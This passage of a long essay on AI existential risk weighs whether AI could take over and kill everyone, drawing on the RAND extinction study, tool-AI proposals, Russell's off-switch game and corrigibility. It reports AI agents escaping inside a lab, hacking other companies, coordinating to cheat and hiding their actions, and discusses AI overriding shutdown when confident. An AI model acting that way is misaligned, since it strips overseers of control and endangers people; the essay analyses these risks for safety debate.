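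Hacking is another fairly direct way to turn intelligence into power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that by March 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could hack as well as a nation state. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which Yudkowsky et al. describe as an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. This ability is worrying, but the nation states that already have it have not taken over the world.

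Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a stronger prediction in September, writing that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. That would be a disaster, and it would give an AI enormous leverage over banks, hospitals and power companies. But it would not give the AI lasting control, because people could disconnect machines, though with terrible consequences, and the AI would depend on people to keep the electricity on.

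Yudkowsky and colleagues also describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of these agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. OpenAI partially disclosed this only at the end of July. These events make two assumptions behind Sable and Karnofsky's argument easier to believe: that AIs might cooperate with each other without permission, and that the public might not find out for months. They are poor evidence that AIs could hold on to power, since the groups were repeatedly wiped out and had to start again.

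A takeover would also need many actions to go right without human help. Skorburg argues that AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that for now this gap protects people from a takeover. If a plan had 500 steps and an agent had a 99% chance of getting each one right, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing the plan without a mistake. Real plans are less fragile than this because a good agent can correct many of its mistakes, but it can't easily undo one that alerts the people it is trying to deceive.

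METR's tests showed a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. Yet METR (2026) judged in the same month that Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and prioritised poorly. METR also said that its tests were too easy to establish the upper limit of the model's ability.

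In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they thought the claim was probably right as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They relied solely on the company's internal report, which they considered far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

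This is the best outside judgement available on whether the AI of mid-2026 could overpower humanity, and it is much more reassuring about those models than about their successors. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Evaluators who call a model safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous have to repeat the judgement for every new model, and METR estimates that new models are now improving about twice as fast.

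## How hard it would be to kill every human being

In the century or so after Columbus, smallpox, other European diseases, war and forced labour killed perhaps nine in ten people in the Americas. The Aztec and Inca empires fell and were never restored. Yet tens of millions of those peoples' descendants are alive today. Step 6 of the argument is that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and a disaster can kill most people or end a civilisation without coming close to that.

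Sienicki and Sienicki count humanity as extinct only when every human has died. A population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, though it presumably will be within about a century. They would count a collapsed civilisation as recovered even if it didn't restore today's institutions or technology. In their account, an AI disaster leads to extinction only if the harm spreads across the world, attempts to stop it fail, and the survivors then fail to adapt.

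### Who is left after 99.99%

If a disaster kills a share *f* of the world's 8.3 billion people, the number of survivors is 8.3 billion × (1 − *f*).

| Share killed | Survivors | About as many people as |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million | The whole world in about 1770 |
| 99% | 83 million | Germany |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | San Francisco |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | A small town |
| 99.9999999% | 8 | A dinner party |

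Raising the death toll from 99% of humanity to 99.99% would mean killing another 82 million people, and killing everyone would then take only 830,000 more deaths. The last stage would probably be the hardest, though, because most survivors would be the people who were hardest to reach.

Whether 830,000 people could continue the species depends on where they are. If the deaths were random, a city of a million would have 100 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one, who might never meet anybody else. Real disasters kill less evenly. A remote island that escaped would still have its families, boats and fields. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

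Humanity is much more likely to survive a disaster if people live in many separate groups. Suppose that 200 communities cut themselves off and each has only a 2% chance of lasting. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the species almost certainly survives. The calculation fails if one cause can reach all 200, such as a change in the climate or an enemy that hunts them down one by one.

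### What the RAND study found

In May 2025 Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill the entire species, setting aside societal collapse and the question of whether an AI would try. Forecasters have often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such figures were much use to governments and examined three particular dangers instead.

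The first was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes three ways the team thought AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive leaders with false messages or technical data, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. But the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the team expects that some people would survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

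The comparison with the dinosaurs is less comforting than it sounds, since that impact wiped out about three-quarters of all species. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, points out that some past cataclysms might have killed off humans if they had happened today. A war could do much less damage than the impact and still be the worst event in human history. But people can survive by storing food, fishing and moving elsewhere, and to kill everyone, a war would have to make all of these fail in every part of the world.

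Vermeer's team took engineered diseases more seriously. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to find them and kill them in some other way. By then it would have lost the people who run its power stations and data centres. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

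The third danger was deliberate overheating of the planet. The team does not expect ordinary global warming to kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere for people to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would play a key part in causing it. The strongest of the three scenarios therefore shows that industry on an existing scale could make the Earth uninhabitable, but it is weak evidence of a danger specific to AI.

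According to the team, an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity and would fail if it lacked any of them. It would need the goal of causing extinction and control over the physical systems that do the killing, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also need to persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and to keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. A person could presumably give it the goal, since Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists people turning AI into a weapon as one of the two broad dangers that worry experts, along with people losing control of it.

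An attacker could also combine methods, so that no single one would have to kill everyone. If two disasters each killed 99% of people, and surviving one did not change anyone's chance of surviving the other, about 830,000 people would survive both (8.3 billion × 0.01 × 0.01). The true number could be higher, because the same remote places might escape both disasters, or lower, because the second disaster would strike people who were already hungry and had no hospitals. The RAND report warns that a small population might survive the attack and then die in the next natural catastrophe.

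Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident in any of the three scenarios. But he thinks that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, and that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. He opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and fund AI safety research.

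The study's design limits how reassuring it can be. Its hypothesis was that no extinction scenario exists. One good scenario would refute this, but failed scenarios could not prove it, because even if all three had failed, a fourth might have worked.

### Walsh's five scenarios and the deadliest viruses

Toby Walsh, who doubts that a superintelligence would have the power to carry out its plans, has ranked five ways AI might kill everyone. He considers the least probable to be a method that nobody is clever enough to foresee, followed by the paperclip maximiser and then a new bioweapon. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* also lists nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation, so these are the two that Walsh considers most probable.

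In Information Age he says that the ranking also runs roughly from the vaguest scenario to the most precise. This is odd, because adding detail normally makes an event less probable. A flood in Rotterdam, for example, is less probable than a flood somewhere in Europe. His vaguest scenario covers every method nobody has thought of, so it is not obvious why it should be ranked least probable. A better reason for the order is that the later scenarios require less of the AI. He thinks superintelligence may still be some distance away, and Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing systems could help start a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis.

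But the chance that a disaster starts is different from the chance that it kills everyone. Nuclear war may well be the easiest of these disasters for AI to cause, but it would leave survivors if the RAND team is right. Misinformation could set people against each other and perhaps bring down governments, but on its own it would leave nearly everyone alive. Walsh's order is reasonable as a ranking of ways AI could do enormous harm, but the top two look much less capable of killing everyone than the bioweapon.

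Walsh thinks that even a bioweapon would probably fail. A virus would have to spread very easily and kill nearly everybody who caught it, but viruses that spread easily are typically less fatal, which he calls a rule of biology. The usual explanation is that people who are dead or bedridden meet fewer others, so a milder strain infects more people and gradually replaces the deadlier one.

In the best-known example, Australia released a virus in 1950 to get rid of its wild rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, and within two years the population had fallen from perhaps 600 million to 100 million. Milder strains then took over, the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance, and numbers recovered. Australia now has about 200 million rabbits.

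This rule is only a tendency, because what evolution favours depends on how a disease passes between hosts. Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it and still spread around the world for centuries.

This tendency is an even weaker guide to a designed organism, because it describes what natural selection does to a virus over many infections, and a new organism has not been through that process. Walsh acknowledges that the danger became more concrete in August 2026, when researchers at Stanford University announced that they had made 16 new viruses with the help of an AI model. A designed virus would also evolve once it began to spread, and it might become milder, but in Australia that happened only after most of the rabbits had died. The tendency is therefore a fairly good reason to expect some people to survive an engineered pandemic, but a poor reason to expect most people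 to.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on dangers to human survival, answered the RAND team a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that the team gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. Its main objection is that the team looked at the wrong stage. Conquerors usually kill enough people to make resistance seem hopeless, and then rule the rest. The Observatory argues that once an AI is in control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

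The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. The deaths amounted to about 0.01% of its population. An AI that could gain control by killing a similar share of people would not need a weapon that kills 99.99% of them.

The example is good evidence that taking control can involve far fewer deaths than extermination, but the bombing did not conquer the Netherlands by itself. A large German army had already invaded. German control was also reversible, and it ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. The occupiers deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which was possible on that scale because they controlled the population registers, police and trains. About a quarter survived, many because other people hid them and because the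 occupation ended. If a superintelligence controlled the whole world, nobody outside could end its control.

One reader of the Observatory's post objects that it changes the question, because RAND deliberately studied techniques that could cause extinction, not loss of control. The objection is only partly fair, because Vermeer says his team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and an AI that first took over and then killed everyone would have succeeded. The same reader says that being in control would not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity. That is true of existing weapons, but an AI that controlled the world's factories could build others.

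The RAND analysis mostly assumes that people are still free to resist and adapt. Its starting hypothesis rests partly on human adaptability. In the pandemic scenario, humanity survives mainly because some communities isolate themselves, which they could do only if the AI did not already run their ports, farms and police. In the geoengineering scenario, the AI has to evade international monitoring, which matters only if the monitors could stop it. The limits on nuclear weapons do not depend on this assumption, because the number of warheads and the area of the world's farmland are the same whoever is in charge. But those limits apply only to a single war with the present stockpile.

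The four capabilities look very different once an AI has lasting control.

| What the AI needs | While people can still stop it | Once it has lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Required | Required for deliberate killing, but not for killing as a side effect |
| Control of the physical systems | It must take this from the people who guard them | It already has this |
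| The ability to deceive people | Required until the attack has succeeded | Hardly required |
| The ability to run without human maintainers | Required before the deaths disrupt its power supply | Still required, but it has time to build robots |

Only the last of these could keep such an AI from killing everyone if it wanted to. An AI might hold lasting control while people still did most of its physical work, just as a king depends on his subjects but can have any one of them executed. While the AI depended on people, exterminating humanity would destroy it too. It could end this dependence by having its workers build their own replacements, which might take years or decades.

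The Observatory is right that gaining control is the hard part and that the ability to exterminate would probably follow. In the six-step argument, the probability of step 6 given step 5 is therefore much higher than the RAND study alone would suggest. The study is still important for the case of an AI that has not taken over. A hidden attack by such an AI would probably leave survivors, so the AI cannot easily skip step 5 by going straight to a plague. The Observatory concedes that its own account is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. The account shows that extermination becomes feasible after a takeover, but it does not establish whether a takeover is feasible or whether the AI would want anybody dead.

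### Extinction without a weapon

An AI's industry could kill people without weapons or any plan to kill anyone. Something similar happened to the Yangtze river dolphin, which probably died out around the beginning of this century. Scientists searched for it for six weeks in 2006 and found none. Nobody had tried to exterminate it, but people fished with nets and hooks, built dams and filled the river with ships, and the dolphin could not survive there.

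Waste heat is the simplest case. The Earth's average temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so if machines gave off *h* terawatts on top of the 120,000 that the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the temperature would rise to roughly:

288 × (1 + *h* / 120,000)^¼

If *h* were 12,000 terawatts, a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, the temperature would be about 295 kelvin, a rise of 7°C. This estimate leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would increase the warming. That much warming would be a disaster, but many people could probably survive by moving to cooler places. The RAND team gives the same reason for thinking that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone. However, if the industry kept doubling every year, no such places would be left a little over three years later.

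Being scattered protects people against bombs and infections, which have to reach each group separately, but not against a change to the whole atmosphere. The earlier example, in which 200 isolated communities were almost certain to preserve the species, assumed that their fates were independent. Communities that depend on the same air and climate could all die in the same decade. A few people might survive in sealed shelters for as long as they had power, spare parts and food.

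The RAND team's conclusion that extinction is not plausible unless somebody intends it depends, like much of the study, on people still being able to stop an AI. The team argues, in part, that nobody could release enough greenhouse gases unintentionally, because doing so would require hiding the work from human observers. But an AI would have to hide its factories only if someone could shut them down. If nobody could, it might release enough of the gases as a by-product of making something else.

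An industry this large would probably come after people had lost control, since governments would hardly allow it otherwise. But that loss might also be gradual. Sienicki and Sienicki note that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden disaster to start it, because people could hand over one decision after another until they had no realistic way of taking them back. An expert writing in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks that extinction could come either quickly, through a rogue AI, or more slowly, through disempowerment, and that such an outcome could be more likely than not. If people lost control slowly, they might never reach a point where they knew they had to resist.

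### Easy before, easy after

While people can still resist, extermination isn't easy in any of the three senses. An attempt would probably fail, because the AI would need all four capabilities at once and would have to reach every isolated group. It would also take a lot of time and equipment, either to produce gases on an industrial scale or to build enough robots to replace the workers it was killing. And people could change the result at many points, for example by noticing a suspicious factory during an inspection or closing an island's harbour. A pandemic might take much less effort to start than the other two attacks, but most of the work would come afterwards, in finding the people it missed.

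If humans lost control of a superintelligent AI, its attempt to kill everyone would probably succeed, at least once it could do without human workers. Resistance would make little difference, which is almost true by definition if humans cannot reverse the AI's control. The time and effort required are less certain. The AI would be covering the planet with industry anyway, which could kill people without extra effort, but deliberately hunting down everyone might be slow.

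People have done something similar to other animals. Rats arrived on the island of South Georgia with sealers and whalers, and ate the eggs and chicks of its seabirds. Between 2011 and 2015 a conservation charity dropped poison from helicopters over about 1,000 square kilometres, wherever rats could live. After a later search with dogs, the charity announced in 2018 that no rats were left. The project took a lot of effort, costing around £10 million and lasting most of a decade, but the rats could not stop it. People would be much harder to find than rats, since they would know that something was hunting them and could hide underground with stored food, but an AI with lasting control could go on searching long after the food ran out.

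## Whether a technology that thinks for itself defeats the purpose of technology

The six-step argument is about what a superintelligence might do to people. A separate argument holds that building one would make no sense even if it harmed nobody, because a technology that thinks for itself defeats the purpose of technology. For example, nobody wants a washing machine that decides for itself whether to wash the clothes. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, though people usually make it in a sentence or two.

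1. Technology is a means to human ends.
2. A machine that thinks for itself has ends of its own.
3. Something with ends of its own is not reliably a means to ours.
4. So a machine that thinks for itself fails as technology.

### Berdyaev, Wiener and Suleyman

The Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev defended premise 1 in a 1933 essay for a journal of Russian exiles in Paris. In *Man and Machine*, a recent translation, Berdyaev (2023) writes that technology is "a means, a tool" and can never be the goal. Berdyaev, a Christian, thought the aims of life had to come from the spirit. He also thought living things have purposes built into them, whereas a clock has only the purpose of whoever made it or wound it up.

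Berdyaev nonetheless believed that people were losing control of their machines. Industry had adopted machinery to make life easier, but it caused mass unemployment. He wrote of machines dictating their own laws, but his explanation doesn't require them to want anything. He thought a mechanism has its own inertia, which can enslave the person who set it up. His essay therefore supports premise 1 but not premise 2.

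In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compares intelligent machines to slaves. He argues that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because an owner wants a slave to be both subservient and intelligent enough to help him, and, he writes, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagines a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and supposes that such slaves must often have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes.

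Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, turned premise 1 into a test for new inventions. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that technology should advance human civilisation and help everyone live happier, healthier lives. He says that "any technology that doesn't achieve this is a failure" and that people should reject it. His team is trying to build superintelligence, but he wants it to be subordinate to people, with real restrictions on its autonomy. He would also rather have several systems that each specialise in a field such as medicine than one that can do everything.

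### Choosing means and choosing ends

Thinking for oneself can mean working out only how to reach an answer, as a schoolgirl does when she does her teacher's sum without help, or deciding what to live for, as a woman does when she chooses to leave the religion she grew up in.

A chess program thinks for itself only as the schoolgirl does. It may find a move that no grandmaster has considered, but it doesn't decide whether to play chess. Wiener's example was a checkers (draughts) program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Many people in 1960 believed that a machine could produce only what someone had put into it, and Wiener rightly took the program as evidence against them. The program's strategy was new, but its programmer had given it the aim of winning.

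Premise 2 is true almost by definition if thinking for oneself means choosing one's own ends, but false if it only means finding one's own methods. The argument seems persuasive because it is easy to confuse the two meanings. A superintelligence would certainly find its own methods, but it doesn't follow that it would choose its own ends. If the orthogonality thesis is true, and more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, then thinking alone doesn't supply a goal, and a brilliant machine could still have only the goals its owner gave it.

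People who use the orthogonality thesis to argue that superintelligence is dangerous therefore can't also rely on premise 2. They can argue that training tends to give an AI goals its makers didn't intend, but that is a claim about engineering, not about what thinking involves. Critics of orthogonality such as Müller and Cannon could defend premise 2 more easily, since they expect a generally intelligent machine to reflect on its goals and perhaps drop them. But they also think such reflection might improve the machine's goals, and if it did, a machine with its own ends might be good for us.

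Wiener's worry doesn't depend on premise 2. He describes an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has done exactly what he programmed it to do. Similarly, a machine that learned to fight by playing war games might find a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country it is supposed to defend. Wiener also recalls W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son.

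The owner of the bottle factory could have switched it off, but Wiener answers that a switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. He compares the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disease that can leave the muscles sound but stops their signals about the body's position from reaching the brain. The patient falls over even though he is strong enough to stand. If a machine works much faster than people do, its owner can be in the same condition, because by the time he understands what it is doing, it has finished.

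A superintelligence would presumably know that the owner wanted money, not bottles, but it might not care. Premise 2 is therefore better in a weaker form: a machine that thinks for itself may pursue the end we gave it in ways we would reject. This is enough to make the machine unreliable, even if it invents no ends of its own.

### Dogs, nurses and members of parliament

A guide dog has goals of its own, such as eating and meeting other dogs, but it is still a very reliable means of crossing the road. Trainers even teach it to disobey an order to go forward when a car is coming, which makes it much more useful than a dog that always obeyed.

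People employ each other on similar terms. A nurse may have a life outside the ward and work mainly to pay her rent, and still look after her patients very well. The hospital relies on her conscience, her wages, colleagues who would notice if she neglected someone, and the possibility of dismissing her.

Voters give their representatives even more freedom. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. He later supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, which many of the electors disliked, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election because he was going to lose.

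So premise 3 is false as a general claim. Whether someone with goals of their own can serve ours depends on how much those goals conflict with ours, and on what we can do if they do. The dog's owner can ask for another dog, the hospital can dismiss the nurse, and the voters could choose somebody else. But the master of Wiener's Greek slave, though legally free to sell him, perhaps couldn't manage without his advice. Similarly, people who let a superintelligence run their hospitals and power stations might be unable to dismiss it long before it had formally taken control of anything.

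The comparisons also hold only if people can tell good service from bad. A blind man soon finds out if his guide dog is careless. But if a doctor were far cleverer than any human, its patients and other doctors might never discover that a different treatment would have been better.

Wiener's remark that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together is true if subservience means following instructions to the letter, since a guide dog needs intelligence to recognize a wrong instruction and disobey it. The remark is doubtful if subservience means wanting only what one's master wants, because a servant with that motive could have any level of intelligence. The master would then, however, depend on a mind he could not check.

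### Whether technology is only a means

Premise 1 is complicated because people have conflicting ends, so a technology can work as intended and still harm people. A landmine serves the army that laid it, but not the child who steps on it years later. Cigarette-rolling machines did exactly what their owners wanted and helped to kill millions of smokers.

They are failures by Suleyman's standard that a technology should benefit humanity. This is a reasonable moral standard, but it concerns results, not who does the thinking. An autonomous AI that cured cancer and left people free to run their own lives would meet it, while an obedient AI that made nerve gas for a terrorist would not. So anyone who uses this standard to argue against machines that think for themselves has to show that those machines would do more harm than good, which doesn't follow from the purpose of technology alone.

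The German philosopher Martin Heidegger objected to premise 1 for a different reason. In his 1954 essay "The Question Concerning Technology", he accepted that technology is a means to an end but thought this description left out what was most important. He argued that modern technology leads people to see everything as stock waiting to be used. Once the Rhine has a hydroelectric plant, the river becomes a supplier of water power, and even its scenery becomes something for the holiday industry to show tour groups. Heidegger added that people become more anxious to master technology as it threatens to slip out of their control, so he would probably have seen the demand that AI remain a tool as another sign of this anxiety.

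Although Heidegger's essay is of little help in choosing between an AI that people can switch off and one they can't, it does suggest that human ends are not fixed before technology arrives to serve them. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made this point more concretely. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. His later essay discusses the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine was rough on the fruit, so breeders produced tomatoes that were tougher and less tasty. It was also expensive, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

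Presumably nobody set out to make tomatoes worse, and the harvester didn't think. Technology can evidently drift away from what people wanted without being intelligent, as Berdyaev also believed, so this example counts against blaming the drift on thinking. But Californians could have given up the harvester at some cost without the machine trying to stop them, whereas a technology that thinks might try.

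### Faulty machines and reasons not to build them

Even if all three premises were true, a machine that thinks for itself could still exist, because it is not a contradiction like a square circle. A bridge that collapses has defeated the purpose of bridges, but it still exists and people still die on it. Likewise, even if an uncontrollable AI would be pointless, companies could build one by mistake, or because it made money for several years before anything went wrong.

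Buyers want a machine that needs no supervision and never does anything they wouldn't have approved. These two demands are close to contradictory, because if the machine's judgement can differ from the buyers', they can't be sure it will meet both. Better design could bring them closer to having both.

It makes more sense to call such a machine a design failure. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control to the point where people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. An AI like that is faulty, like a car whose brakes don't work. A fault is normally a reason to repair the design and try again, but it becomes a reason not to build the machine at all if the fault is likely enough, the harm is bad enough, and nobody could correct it once the machine was running.

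The argument from the purpose of technology doesn't show that a superintelligence would have such a fault or that the fault would be disastrous. Steps 3 to 6 of the main argument are needed for that. The appeal to purpose does bear on who has the burden of proof. If the only point of building a machine is to help people, its builders should have to show that it will. Suleyman seems to agree, since he asks how anyone can know for sure that superintelligence will do much more good than harm. He also says that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to contain and align it.

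Some people might want to create a superintelligence as humanity's child or successor rather than as a tool. Parents don't think something has gone wrong when their daughter develops ambitions of her own, and these people might view an AI's ambitions the same way. The argument from purpose doesn't apply to them, because they aren't trying to make technology in Berdyaev's sense. A better objection is that everyone else would have to live with the AI, and nobody has asked whether they want to.

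### AI that only gives advice

A tool serves its user's goals, while an agent pursues goals by choosing its own actions. Something can be both, like a guide dog. A very capable AI might therefore remain a tool either by not acting at all or by being an agent that acts only on our behalf.

Aristotle imagined shuttles that could weave by themselves, and said that master craftsmen would then need no assistants and masters no slaves. The philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who apply Aristotle's ethics to AI, hope for something similar. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) summarises their view that AI systems should be intelligent tools that help people to flourish, not proxies for human agency. Margaryan agrees, and rejects the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI is "not a tool" but an agent. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate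 its own conduct and reflect on it, which present machines can't do.

Whether AI is an agent depends partly on what "agent" means. Programmers call a system an agent if it chooses actions to pursue a goal, and such systems are now common, whether or not they can reflect on themselves. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July and at times tried to hide what they had done. Calling them tools would not have made them easier to stop. But Margaryan's advice about what people ought to build could be good even if the claim about present machines is wrong.

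In a 2012 critique of the institute that later became MIRI, Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to follow such advice. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A "tool AI", as he called it, would calculate which action would best achieve some result, then show the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation and carry out the action.

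A tool and an agent could be nearly identical inside, which is the main trouble with the proposal to build only tools. A programmer could turn the tool into an agent by adding a step that executes whatever it recommends. A user who always took its advice would have much the same effect. Bostrom has also pointed out that a powerful search for plans may find one that its users never intended and wouldn't want. Reading a plan before carrying it out protects people only if they can understand it, and a superintelligence's plan for reorganising a country's electricity supply might run to a million pages.

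The independent writer Gwern Branwen made a more practical objection in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He argued that agents would be more useful than tools, because waiting for a person to approve every step is slow. Agents would also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to try and which data to examine learns more than one that has to take whatever people give it. Companies that sold only tools would therefore lose customers to companies that sold agents.

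Suppose a task takes 200 steps and an AI needs ten seconds for each. Working alone, it finishes in about 33 minutes. If a person spends two minutes checking every step, the task takes more than seven hours. Few customers would accept that, but they might accept a check of only the five steps that nobody could undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The task would then take about 43 minutes. However, someone has to identify those steps in advance, and a clever enough agent could do serious damage through 200 steps that each looked harmless.

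Gwern's prediction has held up well in programming, where companies now sell agents that write code, run it, read the errors and try again. It is less convincing where a few important decisions matter more than many quick ones. Suleyman reports that a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets its readers, while human doctors solve at most about 20%. The diagnosis is just as valuable if a doctor spends five minutes considering it before treating the patient.

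In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious plan for an AI that doesn't act. Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without having any goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely each possible answer to a question is. Bengio hopes it could speed up research and supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

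A Scientist AI might well be safer than an agent, since it would have no long-term project that people could obstruct. But using it to supervise dangerous agents would help only if everyone who ran one agreed to install it. Armstrong's argument about the Oracle also applies. Anyone who obtained a Scientist AI could connect it to a cruder program with a goal and get a very capable agent, so laboratories would have to guard it almost as carefully as a dangerous agent.

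### A machine with no purpose of its own

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepts that people will want machines that act. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that such a machine's only purpose should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave. This uncertainty is supposed to give the machine a reason to let people switch it off.

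Russell and his colleagues showed how this works in a simple game. Suppose a robot that values only what is good for its owner is deciding whether to throw away a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that she would be glad, which would be worth 40 points, and a 40% chance that the papers matter to her, in which case throwing them out would be worth minus 50 points.

- If it acts without asking, it can expect 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4 points.
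- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it asks, she lets it go ahead when that is good for her and switches it off when it isn't, so it can expect 0.6 × 40 = 24 points.

The robot does best by asking. More generally, suppose U is the value of the action to the owner and she always knows what is good for her. Then leaving the decision to her has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U], the expected value of acting without asking, or 0, the value of not acting.

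Real owners make mistakes, though. If this one decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 24 − 44*e* points, which is better than acting alone as long as she is wrong less than about 45% of the time. An unsure robot would therefore defer even to a rather careless person. But if the robot has studied her for years and is 99% sure that she would be glad, acting alone is worth 39.1 points and asking is worth 39.6 − 40.1*e*. It then defers to her only if she is wrong less than about 1.2% of the time, and hardly anyone is that reliable.

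The more confident Russell's robot is that it knows what we want, the less reason it has to obey us, and a superintelligence would presumably learn a great deal about us. Yudkowsky has made this objection. A supporter of Russell's could reply that we should be pleased if a machine that really knows what we want acts on it, but people need an off switch mainly for when the machine is confident and wrong, and Russell's robot would then ignore it. Wiener advised us to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire. Russell's method makes this less urgent at the start, but we still have to be sure eventually.

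In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) would instead make obedience the goal. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it, and they want a model whose overriding objective is to give designated people the power to guide, correct and control it. In an interview with Wilbin, Harms proposes that this should be the AI's only objective, with no moral values and no separate goal of avoiding harm. Other researchers tend to treat corrigibility as a constraint on an AI's other goals, but those goals give the AI a motive to look for a way around the constraint.

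Such an AI's own goal would be to remain a tool for someone else's goals. If people could build one, premise 3 would be false even for a superintelligence. But a machine without moral values would be only as good as the people in charge of it, and Del Pinal and colleagues found that models with obedient principles were less safe when users asked for help with harmful activities. Such an AI may also be hard to build. Harms thinks nearly every current training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down, the opposite of what he wants them to learn.

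### Microsoft's draft code

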